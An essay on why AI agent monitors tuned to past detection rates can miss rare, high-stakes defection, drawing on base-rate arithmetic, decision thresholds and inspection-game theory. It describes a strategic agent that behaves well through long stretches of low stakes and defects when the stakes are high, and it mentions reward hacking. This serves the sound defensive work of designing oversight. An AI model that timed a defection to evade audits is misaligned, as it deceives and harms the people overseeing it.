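# Why monitors tuned to base rates can miss rare, high-stakes defection by capable AI

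## What a monitor's threshold depends on

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as writing and running code, browsing the web and operating other programs, sometimes alongside other agents. Monitoring an agent means checking what it does, while it works or afterwards, so that people can step in when it makes a mistake, exceeds its permissions or acts against the interests of those it works for. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, points out that a failure can do more harm when the agent has more access or the task has higher stakes. Its examples of high-stakes settings include critical national infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research.

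Agents produce far more activity than people could read, so most of the checking is automatic. A monitor, often another language model, scores a run, which is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish, for signs of misbehaviour. Operators choose a threshold, and a run that scores above it raises an alarm and goes to a person, or to a stronger and slower system, for a closer check. Operators also select some runs for a closer check regardless of their score. Both kinds of closer check are called audits, and the audit rate is the share of runs of a given kind that are audited. Coverage is the share of all agent activity that is monitored.

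Language models now commonly do the scoring, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that they may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which probes read a model's internal activity, a second model reviews what the agent did, an investigating agent looks further into it, and people respond to what is left. The company also audits its current internal traffic separately. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that an earlier OpenAI monitor for coding agents looked at sessions only after they had ended. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) judge that monitors are already the main form of oversight for agents that developers use in-house.

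OpenAI put the extra computing for its new monitoring at about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), and each alarm sent to a person takes time to review. Operators therefore want a threshold that doesn't raise more alarms than their reviewers can handle, and an obvious guide is how often misbehaviour has been found so far. That guide may fail badly against an agent that behaves well for a very long time and then breaks the rules once, when the stakes are high.

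### One defection in ten million runs

A defection is an action that an agent knowingly takes against the interests or instructions of those it works for. The value of a defection alarm depends on several quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all runs that involve misbehaviour, which operators usually estimate from past detections. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that a check catches a violation when one occurs, and the miss rate is one minus *d*. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags.

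Suppose that a developer's agents complete ten million runs, and that exactly one of them contains a defection. The monitor is a good one, with a detection probability of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a flagged run really contains the defection:

P(defection | alarm) = *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

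With *p* at one in ten million, the probability that a flagged run is a defection is about 0.000095, or one in 10,500. If ten million runs include one defection, the monitor has a 95% chance of flagging it. The monitor also flags one in a thousand of the 9,999,999 harmless runs, which produces about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer who checked forty alarms a day would need 250 working days to get through them all, and would very likely find one defection.

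Raising the detection probability hardly helps, because even at 100% there would still be 10,000 false alarms for every true one. At the current detection probability, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in 10.5 million for false and true alarms to be equally common. Plain accuracy is no use as a measure here, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in about 9,999,999 of ten million runs.

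### Why operators raise the threshold

Computer security researchers faced this base-rate problem with programs that search system logs for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson considers a hypothetical installation with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It could produce a million log records a day and face perhaps two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Counting ten records as one event, that is 100,000 events a day, two of which are attempted intrusions.

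Axelsson then calculated what share of the alarms would be real. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, there would be two true alarms and one false one a day, so 66% would be real. A more realistic detection probability of 70% lowers the share only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in a thousand, there are a hundred false alarms a day, and even with perfect detection only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited much more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise an attack.

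Most detectors of the day fell short of what Axelsson required, though the best came close. Several of those whose published test results he collected had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this scenario, which would leave somewhere between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand correct. Nobody had run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson turned to research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. It suggested that most people will have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. An operator can easily reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then catches fewer real attacks too.

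A later article, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The same dilemma applies to AI monitors. The news site OpenTools, in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reported on a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking (agents gaming the measure that scores them) in agents' logs, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Reviewers were expected to be overwhelmed even at that ratio of three to two, which is far lower than 10,000 to one.

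The first reader of an alarm no longer has to be a person, as it did in 2000, and this affects how far Axelsson's argument applies today. If a second automatic check reviews the alarms from the example's monitor, catching 95% of the defections that reach it and flagging 1% of the harmless runs, the 10,000 false alarms fall to 100, while overall detection falls from 95% to about 90%. These figures require the two checks to make their mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption for two language models that may flag the same harmless runs and miss the same defections. Still, a false alarm that uses a little computing is less of a nuisance than one that tries a person's patience, so there is less pressure to raise the threshold.

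Axelsson's model also treats every intrusion alike, as he partly acknowledges, and has no term for the harm a missed intrusion does. It gives the share of alarms that will be real, which is what a tired reviewer cares about, but an operator choosing a threshold needs to know how much harm the missed intrusions would have done.

### Putting a price on a miss

Statistical decision theory supplies the missing term. Let *C*<sub>F</sub> be the cost of a false alarm, mainly the reviewer's time, and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that an alarm would have prevented. (If the monitor reads a run only after it has ended, that may be less than the whole damage.) The monitor gives a run some score *s*. Its likelihood ratio compares how probable that score is under each hypothesis:

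*L*(*s*) = P(*s* | defection) / P(*s* | harmless)

A ratio of 100 means defections produce this score a hundred times as often as harmless runs do. A ratio of 1 means the score carries no information. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a run with this score contains a defection are the ratio multiplied by the prior odds, *p*/(1 − *p*).

Letting the run pass has an expected cost of P(defection | *s*) × *C*<sub>M</sub>. Flagging it has an expected cost of P(harmless | *s*) × *C*<sub>F</sub>. It pays to flag when letting the run pass would cost more, and rearranging that inequality gives the rule:

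flag when *L*(*s*) > (1 − *p*)/*p* × *C*<sub>F</sub>/*C*<sub>M</sub>

If *p* is again one in ten million and a false alarm costs $50, then (1 − *p*)/*p* is very nearly ten million. If a miss costs $10,000, the threshold is 10,000,000 × 50/10,000, or about 50,000, so a run is worth reviewing only if its score is at least that many times as likely under defection as under harmless work. If a miss costs $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.5. Because this is below 1, a run would be worth reviewing even if its score gave no evidence either way, or was mild evidence of harmless work.

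The monitor in the earlier example illustrates what these bars mean in practice. If its output is treated as a plain yes or no, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.001, or 950, and silence has a ratio of 0.05/0.999, or about 0.05.

| Cost of a miss | Bar for the likelihood ratio | Review runs with an alarm (ratio 950)? | Review runs without one (ratio 0.05)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50,000 | No | No |
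| $1 million | 500 | Yes | No |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| $20 billion | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |

Auditing the flagged runs becomes worthwhile when a missed defection costs about $526,000, because checking 10,000 false alarms at $50 each costs $500,000 and gives a 95% chance of stopping the one defection. Auditing the unflagged runs as well would cost about another $500 million and catch only the 5% of cases that the monitor misses, so it becomes worthwhile only when a missed defection costs about $10 billion. A monitor that gives graded scores allows finer choices between these two policies.

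A likelihood-ratio threshold of 50,000 also limits the review workload. The likelihood ratio averages at most 1 over harmless runs, so at most one harmless run in 50,000 can reach the threshold. Among ten million runs, that is at most 200 false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 guarantees no such limit, so the number of reviews depends entirely on how well the monitor separates harmless runs from harmful ones.

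A low base rate does not by itself justify a high threshold. The threshold depends on the base rate and the harm from a miss together, so if defections become ten times rarer but ten times more damaging, it stays the same. Safety engineers have combined probability and severity in this way for decades. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI agents, defining risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity and measuring each separately. It leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

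But their severity scale is narrow. It weights a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1, so an agent with grave violations in 1% of its runs gets the same safety score, 0.99, as an agent with minor ones in 4%. In the example above, the harm from two misses differs by a factor of 100,000. The scale's weights differ by at most a factor of four, so an operator who used it to set thresholds would come close to simply counting violations.

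A fair objection to the billion-dollar row of the table is that nobody knows the figure. Doubling the supposed cost of a miss halves the bar, so someone who assumes a large enough disaster can justify reviewing anything. But the bar is just as sensitive to *p*, which is no better known when the event has never happened. Uncertainty about the cost of a miss is a reason to work through a range of values rather than leave the cost out, which amounts to assuming the same unstated value for every run.

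### What "tuned to base rates" can mean

Operators can tune monitoring to base rates in several ways, and they can do one without the others.

An operator may set the threshold by how often violations occur. If violations have been rare and reviewers are complaining, the operator raises the threshold until the number of alarms looks proportionate. This is the mistake just described, leaving out *C*<sub>M</sub>, and it is fairly easy to fix because the monitor still scores every run. The operator can keep a high threshold for runs that tidy up documentation and use a much lower one for runs that can move money or change security settings.

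Developers may also allocate audits and monitoring coverage according to where they have found misbehaviour before. Imagine 9.9 million routine coding runs that have yielded 99 detections of minor rule-breaking, and 100,000 runs with access to sensitive systems that have yielded none. A developer that allocates audits in proportion to past detections would spend all of them on the routine runs. If no monitor read the sensitive runs, lowering the threshold would not help, because those runs have no scores. monika_j and Hobbhahn rightly say that a developer should prove separately that monitors run in every internal setting and that they would detect an agent acting outside its developer's control.

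Past detections are a poor measure of the base rate. Leaving false alarms aside, the rate an operator observes is the true rate multiplied by coverage and by the detection probability. If monitors see half of all activity and catch 60% of the violations in it, the observed rate is 30% of the true rate. If coverage is zero, the observed rate is zero however often the agents commit violations. Using the observed rate to set the threshold compounds the error, because a stricter threshold catches fewer violations, which lowers the estimate of *p* and seems to justify an even stricter threshold. The operator can't detect this loop from the monitoring data, because fewer detections look like fewer violations.

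Finally, developers may test a monitor only on typical misbehaviour. The detection probability they measure may then not apply to the case that matters most, which may look quite different. Axelsson found a similar problem in a large US evaluation of intrusion detectors, where detection fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same AI monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful cases, depending on how the testers had produced them.

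Reviewers would struggle to notice a gap of that size. In the ten-million-run example, a miss rate of 0.2% gives about 10,000 false alarms per true one, and a miss rate of 23% gives about 13,000. The expected loss from a single billion-dollar defection, however, rises from $2 million to $230 million. Axelsson found that the detection probability hardly affects the share of alarms that are true, so operators can learn almost nothing about what they are missing from that share, even though they see it every day. The evaluation organisation METR suggests in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that measured performance can inform how much monitoring an agent needs, but this works only if the test cases resemble the violations that would do serious harm.

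### When the base rate responds to the monitoring

So far *p* has been a fixed number, like the frequency of a disease. Axelsson introduces the subject with a medical example in which a test is 99% accurate and the illness affects one person in 10,000, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. A clinic's new test does not change how common the illness is, but intruders react to the defences they meet. Axelsson expected the more savvy among them to vary their methods once detectors were on the market.

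A strategic agent chooses whether and when to defect based on what it could gain and how likely it is to be detected. For such an agent, *p* depends on the stakes of the run, the threshold and the audit rate, so an operator who changes the monitoring also changes *p*. More auditing may deter the agent, or it may just move the defection to another run.

An agent that chooses when to defect can do far more damage than one that defects at random. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million runs offer the chance to do $1 billion of damage and the rest only $10,000, and that there is again one defection. If it falls on a run at random, the expected loss is about $110,000, nearly all of it from the one-in-10,000 chance that it lands on a high-stakes run. If the agent waits for a high-stakes run, the loss is $1 billion, about 9,000 times as much. In both cases, the base rate over all runs is the same and the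 agent's record is spotless until it defects. But when the agent waits, the rate among high-stakes runs is one in a thousand, so the bar for flagging one of those runs falls from 0.5 to 0.00005, low enough that auditing every one of them is worth the $50 per audit.

Frequency is a decent guide to ordinary failure. An agent that misreads instructions will do so in low-stakes runs as well as in high-stakes ones, so an operator can discover the problem before much is at stake. Rabanser and colleagues limit their measures to this kind of failure, covering natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks. Small failures also add up. A thousand violations at $10,000 each cost $10 million, and an operator who moved every audit to the high-stakes runs would miss most of them. But an operator can't infer from a strategic agent's good behaviour in low-stakes runs that it will behave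 well in high-stakes ones, because an agent that is waiting to defect would behave just as well when little is at stake as one that never will.

How much this matters depends on whether agents who know or suspect that they are being checked, including people, firms, states and AI systems, behave well through long stretches of low stakes and defect when the stakes are high. It also depends on how much more often monitoring based on past frequency misses such defections than monitoring based on the stakes.

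## Game theory: how much auditing deters a violation

The mathematical study of violators who choose when to act began with arms control. In the early 1960s, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of treaty inspection (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation published one of the first models in 1962. In it, an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods, and a violation could come in any of them. In 1966, Michael Maschler added an inspector who announces the inspection policy in advance. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, recasts the problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), lists later applications to insurance audits and environmental surveillance.

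In these inspection games, an inspector with limited resources checks a party that may gain by breaking a rule. The threshold rule for monitors took the base rate of violations as given, but in these games the violator chooses it. Arms control officials have often complained that game theorists always assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing that compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what would happen if it cheated. The same analysis is needed for an AI agent, and doing it does not imply that the agent intends to defect.

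### The deterrence condition

In a single run, the agent either complies or commits a violation, and the operator either audits the run or does not. The agent gets zero for complying, gains *g* from an undetected violation, and loses *ℓ* if an audit catches the violation. An audit costs the operator *c* and catches a violation with probability *d*. A violation does harm *H*, and detecting it averts *D* of that harm. (*D* is also the cost of a miss in the threshold rule.) The table gives the operator's average payoff first and the agent's second.

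| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Operator audits | −*c*, 0 | −*c* − *H* + *dD*, (1 − *d*)*g* − *dℓ* |
| Operator does not audit | 0, 0 | −*H*, *g* |

If the operator audits a share *q* of such runs at random, a violation fails with probability *qd* and succeeds otherwise. On average it brings the agent (1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdℓ*. Violating is no better than complying when this is zero or less, which rearranges to the deterrence condition:

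*qd* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *ℓ*)

Avenhaus gives the same result for a state under a treaty, as an upper limit on the probability that inspectors miss a violation. The limit falls as the gain from a violation grows relative to the loss from the sanction. Only the ratio of gain to loss matters, so the units are arbitrary. In the next table, the loss stays at 9 while the gain rises.

| Gain *g* (loss *ℓ* = 9) | Required chance of catching a violation, *qd* | Audit rate if *d* = 0.95 | Audit rate if *d* = 0.8 |
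|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 50% | 53% | 62.5% |
| 36 | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| 99 | 92% | 96.5% | Out of reach |
| 200 | 96% | Out of reach | Out of reach |

When the gain is 1, auditing one run in eight is enough to deter the agent, even with the weaker audit. When the gain is 99, an operator whose audits catch 80% of violations cannot deter the agent even by auditing every run, because deterrence requires 92%. The largest gain that an operator can deter is *d*/(1 − *d*) times the loss, which is four times the loss at a detection probability of 0.8 and nineteen times at 0.95. Above that limit, more audits may still catch violations without deterring any. To restore deterrence, the operator has to improve detection, raise the loss, or reduce the gain.

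### Why serious violations are rare

The condition gives the audit rate that would deter the agent, but an operator won't necessarily keep auditing at that rate. If the agent is sure to comply, the operator saves *c* by not auditing. Without audits, the agent does better by violating, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and frequent enough audits lead the agent back to compliance. So if audits can deter the agent, and auditing is worthwhile when a violation is certain, no pair of fixed choices is stable. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both sides randomize their choices.

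In that equilibrium the operator audits at exactly the rate that leaves the agent indifferent, *q* = *g*/(*d*(*g* + *ℓ*)). The agent violates at the rate that leaves the operator indifferent. An audit costs *c* and averts *dD* if there is a violation to find, so the two balance when the violation rate *p* satisfies *pdD* = *c*, which gives

*p* = *c*/(*dD*)

With audits that cost $50 and catch 95% of violations, the equilibrium violation rate is one run in 190 if detection averts $10,000 of harm, and one in 19 million if it averts $1 billion. A developer who completed ten million runs at the higher stakes would expect about half a violation, with roughly a 59% chance that none had occurred. The rate multiplied by the harm equals the audit cost divided by the detection rate (*c*/*d*), or about $53 a run, in both cases, so serious violations in this model are much rarer than petty ones but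 do the same expected harm in total.

Violations are rare because the operator audits. Suppose a violation gains the agent 1 if undetected and loses it 9 if detected, and an audit detects a violation with probability 0.8. At an audit rate of 12.5%, a violation brings the agent nothing on average. If the operator sees the clean record, concludes that the audits are a waste, and cuts the rate to 10%, the average gain rises to 0.2. In the simple model, every strategic agent then violates at every opportunity, so the violation rate jumps from almost zero to one. A real population would probably respond less abruptly. *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky* (Rasmusen, 1992) explains that nobody in such an equilibrium needs to randomize. The population can instead consist of many slightly different individuals, each with a definite preference that the other side cannot see. A small cut in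 audits then changes the behavior only of those who were nearly indifferent.

Avenhaus applied the model to Munich's public transport, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. A fare dodger gains the fare, so the model implies an audit rate equal to the fare divided by the fine, which roughly matched the actual figures. The model also implies that fare dodging settles at the level where fines cover the cost of the inspectors, which had not happened in Munich. Avenhaus suggests that regular dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked, and that inspectors didn't account enough for differences in when and how often passengers travel. The audit rate was therefore about right on average but too low for the passengers most inclined to cheat. In related work on arms control, inspection effort has to be higher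 where cheating is more profitable, which leads to separate audit rates for different tiers of stakes.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) describes the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is to treat a decision involving other decision-makers as though one were alone with nature. The chance of rain does not depend on whether a person stays home to avoid it, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police officers who also make choices. An operator who sets the audit rate by the frequency of past violations commits this fallacy if the agent is strategic, though not if it is merely careless.

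Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded that a heavier penalty reduces enforcement but not crime. The equilibrium violation rate, *c*/(*dD*), does not depend on the penalty, *ℓ*. If the penalty rises from 9 to 99 while the gain stays at 1, the required chance of catching a violation falls from 10% to 1%, so the inspector audits about a tenth as often and violations stay as common as before. Tsebelis contrasted this with the usual economic view that offenders calculate, so higher penalties reduce offending.

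In Rasmusen's American football example, a captain who grows jealous of his pass receivers comes to dislike passing, but in equilibrium he still passes on 4 plays in 15. The defence knows he is reluctant to pass, so it prepares for passes less often. In Rasmusen's version where the defence cannot tell a jealous captain from an ordinary one, the jealous captain never passes and the ordinary one passes on 8 plays in 15, which still averages 4 in 15. Likewise, if an auditor cannot tell which agents especially dislike getting caught, that dislike would change those agents' conduct but not the overall rate of violations.

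Critics also questioned whether a single encounter between two players is a fair model of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argued for a repeated game, Ordeshook argued for more than two players, and Tsebelis replied to both. Repetition seems the more important point for AI developers, who oversee the same model through millions of runs. An inspector who expects to return tomorrow has a reason to audit today, even when today's audit alone wouldn't justify the effort. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) analyses one such inspector, who faces a population of short-sighted offenders and must steer their behaviour over time.

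The paradox holds only where deterrence was already achievable, and this limit matters more here than any of these replies. In the earlier example, with a gain of 99, a loss of 9 and audits that catch 80% of violations, the agent always violates, whatever the audit rate. If the loss rises to 99, the required chance of catching a violation drops to 50%, which the operator can achieve, and the violation rate falls from 1 to *c*/(*dD*). At high stakes, then, a heavier penalty may restore deterrence.

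Even so, successful deterrence can undermine enforcement. In the model of *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a high fine keeps crime low but also narrows the range of monitoring that an authority can sustain, sometimes so much that harsher punishment deters less. An AI developer could face the same problem if a long period without findings makes it hard to justify paying for reviewers.

### What commitment changes

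Some violations remain in equilibrium because the inspector audits only when an audit is worth the resources it uses at that moment. If the operator instead announces an audit rate just above *g*/(*d*(*g* + *ℓ*)) in advance and is credibly bound to carry it out, compliance is always the agent's better choice.

Commitment can save the operator a lot of money. Suppose an audit costs $50 and catches 80% of violations, detection averts all the harm, and the violator gains 1 if undetected and loses 9 if caught. Without commitment, the operator loses *c*/*d*, or $62.50 a run on average, counting both audits and harm. With commitment, it audits 12.5% of runs, suffers no violations and spends $6.25 a run. In general, commitment multiplies the total cost by *g*/(*g* + *ℓ*), so it saves less as the violator's gain grows relative to the loss. If the gain is 27, the committed operator must audit about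 94% of runs and spends $46.88 a run, which saves only a quarter. If the gain is too large for any audit rate to deter violations, commitment saves nothing.

Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that in general for games of this kind, if the inspector commits to the same audit probability as in the ordinary equilibrium, the other side complies. The inspector is then better off, and the other side's payoff is unchanged. He suggests making the commitment with a roulette wheel or any other randomising device whose odds an outsider can verify. A developer might use software that selects runs at random, together with an audit budget that nobody can cut mid-year. The commitment would be needed most when every agent is complying, because every audit then comes back clean and looks like a waste of money.

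Commitment also removes the penalty paradox, at least in the setting studied in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026). The agents are people who might misreport their circumstances to obtain welfare benefits or credit, such as applicants to a US income support programme that requires them to declare less than $2,000 in countable assets. The authority commits to an audit probability for each kind of claim, and the claimants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the authority. Even under that pessimistic assumption, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the authority, because it no longer relaxes its audits in response.

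Das and colleagues also compared a policy fixed in advance with one that adjusts the audit probabilities to the number of claims of each kind received. Under their assumptions, including that no single claimant can shift the overall pattern of claims, adjusting brings no advantage. That is some evidence against constantly adjusting audits to the latest figures, though claims are not detected violations. In the variant that Andreozzi (2004) analyses in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, the inspector also commits first, but giving the inspector stronger incentives to enforce the law makes infractions more frequent.

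### When the check can accuse the innocent

So far an audit has never flagged a harmless run. Avenhaus lets the inspector run a statistical test that has both a false alarm rate *f* and a miss rate, and he drops the direct cost of inspecting. If the inspector's only choice is whether to run the test, full compliance is still not an equilibrium, because testing a party that always complies produces nothing but false alarms. With *C*<sub>F</sub> as the operator's cost of a false alarm, the odds of a violation settle at

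*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*f* × *C*<sub>F</sub>)/(*d* × *D*)

This is the threshold rule for monitors with the inequality replaced by an equality. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is *d*/*f*, and the base rate settles where acting on an alarm is only just worthwhile. An operator who estimated that base rate accurately and applied the rule would find alarms barely worth pursuing, however high the stakes, because the agent's own choices had set the base rate at that level.

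Avenhaus then changes the rules. The inspector now tests every time, chooses the false alarm rate (in effect, the threshold) and announces it credibly. A complying party still suffers now and then from a false alarm, which costs it some amount *m*, smaller than *ℓ*. Compliance is the better choice when

*d* ≥ (*g* + *fm*)/(*g* + *ℓ*)

False alarms weaken deterrence a little because they also punish compliance. The inspector's best policy is the lowest false alarm rate that still deters violations. That rate depends on what a violation would be worth to the violator and on how well the test separates harmless conduct from harmful, but not on the base rate of violations.

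In one example, a monitor's scores for harmless runs follow a bell curve, and its scores for violations follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. The loss is 9 and *m* is negligible. Deterring a violation with a gain of 1 requires a 10% chance of detection, which the monitor reaches while flagging about one in 100,000 harmless runs. Deterring one with a gain of 99 requires a 92% chance, and the monitor must flag about one in 19 harmless runs to reach it.

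*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the announced test to an inspectee who can spread a violation over several stages, as with small diversions of nuclear material. If neither side cares when detection comes, only the overall false alarm rate and the overall miss rate matter, and the same equation fixes the balance between them. That equation uses the miss rate for the diversion pattern that is hardest to detect, and the best test minimizes that rate. The equivalent for an AI monitor would be its miss rate on the violations it is worst at detecting.

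### Dresher's game over several periods

Dresher's game models auditing when the number of inspections is limited and the violator can count them. In each period, the inspector decides whether to use an inspection while the other side decides whether to comply or violate. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, which ends the game. In von Stengel's version, the inspector gets +1 for a caught violation, −1 for a successful one and 0 for compliance throughout, and the violator gets the opposite payoffs.

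The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation. These are the inspector's payoffs, depending on what happens in the first period:

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | +1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because the inspector has used the only inspection and the agent can violate freely in the second period. The bottom left entry is 0 because the inspector can still inspect in the second period, so the agent complies. If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability *q*, the left column averages −*q* and the right column 2*q* − 1. They are equal when *q* is one third, and the game is then worth −1/3 to the inspector. The agent violates in the first period with the same probability, one third.

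That value becomes an entry in the next larger game, which is why the method is called recursive. With three periods and one inspection, saving the inspection while the agent complies leads to the two-period game, so only the bottom left entry changes, from 0 to −1/3. The two columns now have equal expected payoffs when *q* is one quarter, and the game is worth −1/2. With one inspection and *n* periods, the inspector's expected loss is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), or 0.82 for ten periods.

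A caught violation can also be bad for the inspector, because the treaty has failed to prevent it. If it is half as bad as a successful one, the inspector's expected loss in the two-period game is 2/3 without commitment. An inspector who commits to the one-third probability has an expected loss of only 1/3, because the agent complies while an inspection remains. After the last inspection is used, the agent violates whenever it wants to. A developer with a monthly audit quota would therefore benefit from not letting agents see how many audits are left.

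Inspectors usually don't know about the violations they have missed. Von Stengel shows that in his game this doesn't matter, because the best inspection probability is the same however many violations have already succeeded. He also proves that this is true only if the penalty for a caught violation is proportional to the gain it would have brought. Otherwise, the best probability depends on what is at stake at that moment, and no single probability is right throughout for an inspector who doesn't know the stakes.

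The best inspection schedule also depends on whether detection ends the game. In Dresher's game it does, and an inspector with one inspection for twenty periods uses it in the first period with probability 1/21. Ferguson and Melolidakis consider a polluter with twenty truckloads of toxic waste, who pays when an inspector catches him dumping one but then continues. With equivalent payoffs for each load, the inspector should use the only inspection on the first day with probability 1/2. Results for one kind of game can't safely be applied to the other, so a developer would need to decide in advance whether a single caught defection takes a model out of service.

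### When only full inspection deters

In nuclear smuggling, the potential gain far exceeds any ordinary loss. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat et al., 2011) fitted a game to publicly available data to test whether US authorities could deter terrorists without inspecting every container. It concluded that partial inspection could work in theory, but that in practice the authorities would probably need to inspect every container unless they credibly threatened costly retaliation. This finding held under varied assumptions.

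*Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) restates the formulas, which are the deterrence condition in different symbols. Let *v* be the value of a successful attack to the smuggler and *a* the cost of acquiring and smuggling one weapon. The smuggler gains *v* − *a* from success and loses *a* from failure, so deterrence requires a detection probability of 1 − *a*/*v*. If the weapon costs 1% of what the attack is worth, inspectors need a 99% chance of finding it. Even if they opened every container, they would need nearly perfect detectors to reach that level.

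The threat of retaliation lowers this figure because it makes success less attractive and failure more painful. If retaliation would cause the smuggler a loss equal to half the value of the attack, whether or not the attack succeeds, the required chance falls from 99% to 49%. This works only if the smuggler believes the threat. Shan and Zhuang let the defender decide afterwards whether to retaliate, and find that empty threats can occur in equilibrium when retaliation is expensive or when failing to follow through does little harm to the defender's reputation. Deterring the smuggler then takes more inspection than if retaliation were certain.

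### Inspection games with AI systems

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the two-by-two game to a pair of AI models in training. A solver answers problems and an auditor decides whether to challenge each answer. The solver gets some extra benefit Ω from misbehaving, for instance by giving a persuasive wrong answer. It receives the reward *r*<sub>A</sub> if it passes an audit or escapes one, and the lower reward *r*<sub>M</sub> if an audit finds misbehaviour. The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for a correct catch, and pays *r*<sub>fp</sub> for a false accusation and *r*<sub>audit</sub> for each audit. In equilibrium:

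audit rate = Ω/(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>)

share of well-behaved answers = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>)/(*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>)

The first line is the deterrence condition for a perfect audit, with Ω as the gain and *g* + *ℓ* as the drop in reward. The second reduces to a violation rate of *c*/*D* when false accusations cost nothing. This produces Tsebelis's paradox, in which doubling the drop in reward halves the auditing but leaves the share of well-behaved answers unchanged, so the paper warns that stronger penalties can weaken the auditor's incentive to look. Agarwal and colleagues add that training will not generally settle at this equilibrium, since both models keep adjusting to each other, and therefore use a controller that changes the rewards during training.

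They tested the idea on a small coding model with seven billion parameters, using copies of it as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or abstained. After each round of training, the controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked best while still trying the uncertain ones. With this controller, the share of held-out samples with a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62% when the solver trained without an auditor. On a separate coding benchmark, the share of wrong programs was 57%, compared with 84% for the simpler fixed set, but the model also abstained much more often and solved fewer problems overall.

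This is decent evidence that rewards which adapt to both models can reduce wrong answers, though it rests on one training run per method. The experiment is only loosely relevant to deterrence, because it compared ways of setting rewards and did not test whether an agent that knows it may be audited will forgo one valuable violation. A program that fails its tests is usually an error, and the results don't indicate that the solver knew which of its programs were wrong. No single answer had high stakes or offered the solver more than the thousands of others it was rewarded for.

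### What an AI system has to lose

All these results depend on *ℓ*, the loss a violator expects if an audit catches it. A fare dodger minds paying the fine, and a government has some reason to fear sanctions. An operator can stop an AI agent's run, withdraw its permissions, or retrain or retire the model, but it is not obvious that any of these is a loss to the agent. If *ℓ* is zero, the deterrence condition becomes *qd* ≥ 1, so any gain makes a violation worthwhile unless detection is certain.

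Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by defining incentives in terms of training. A model has an incentive to do something when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A penalty in this sense changes the model only after a violation has occurred. It may well reduce misbehaviour that occurs often in training, but a defection that an agent would commit only in a rare, high-stakes run may never occur there, and so may never be penalised. The *r*<sub>M</sub> in their formula is a training reward, and a deployed agent may not weigh anything like it when deciding whether to defect.

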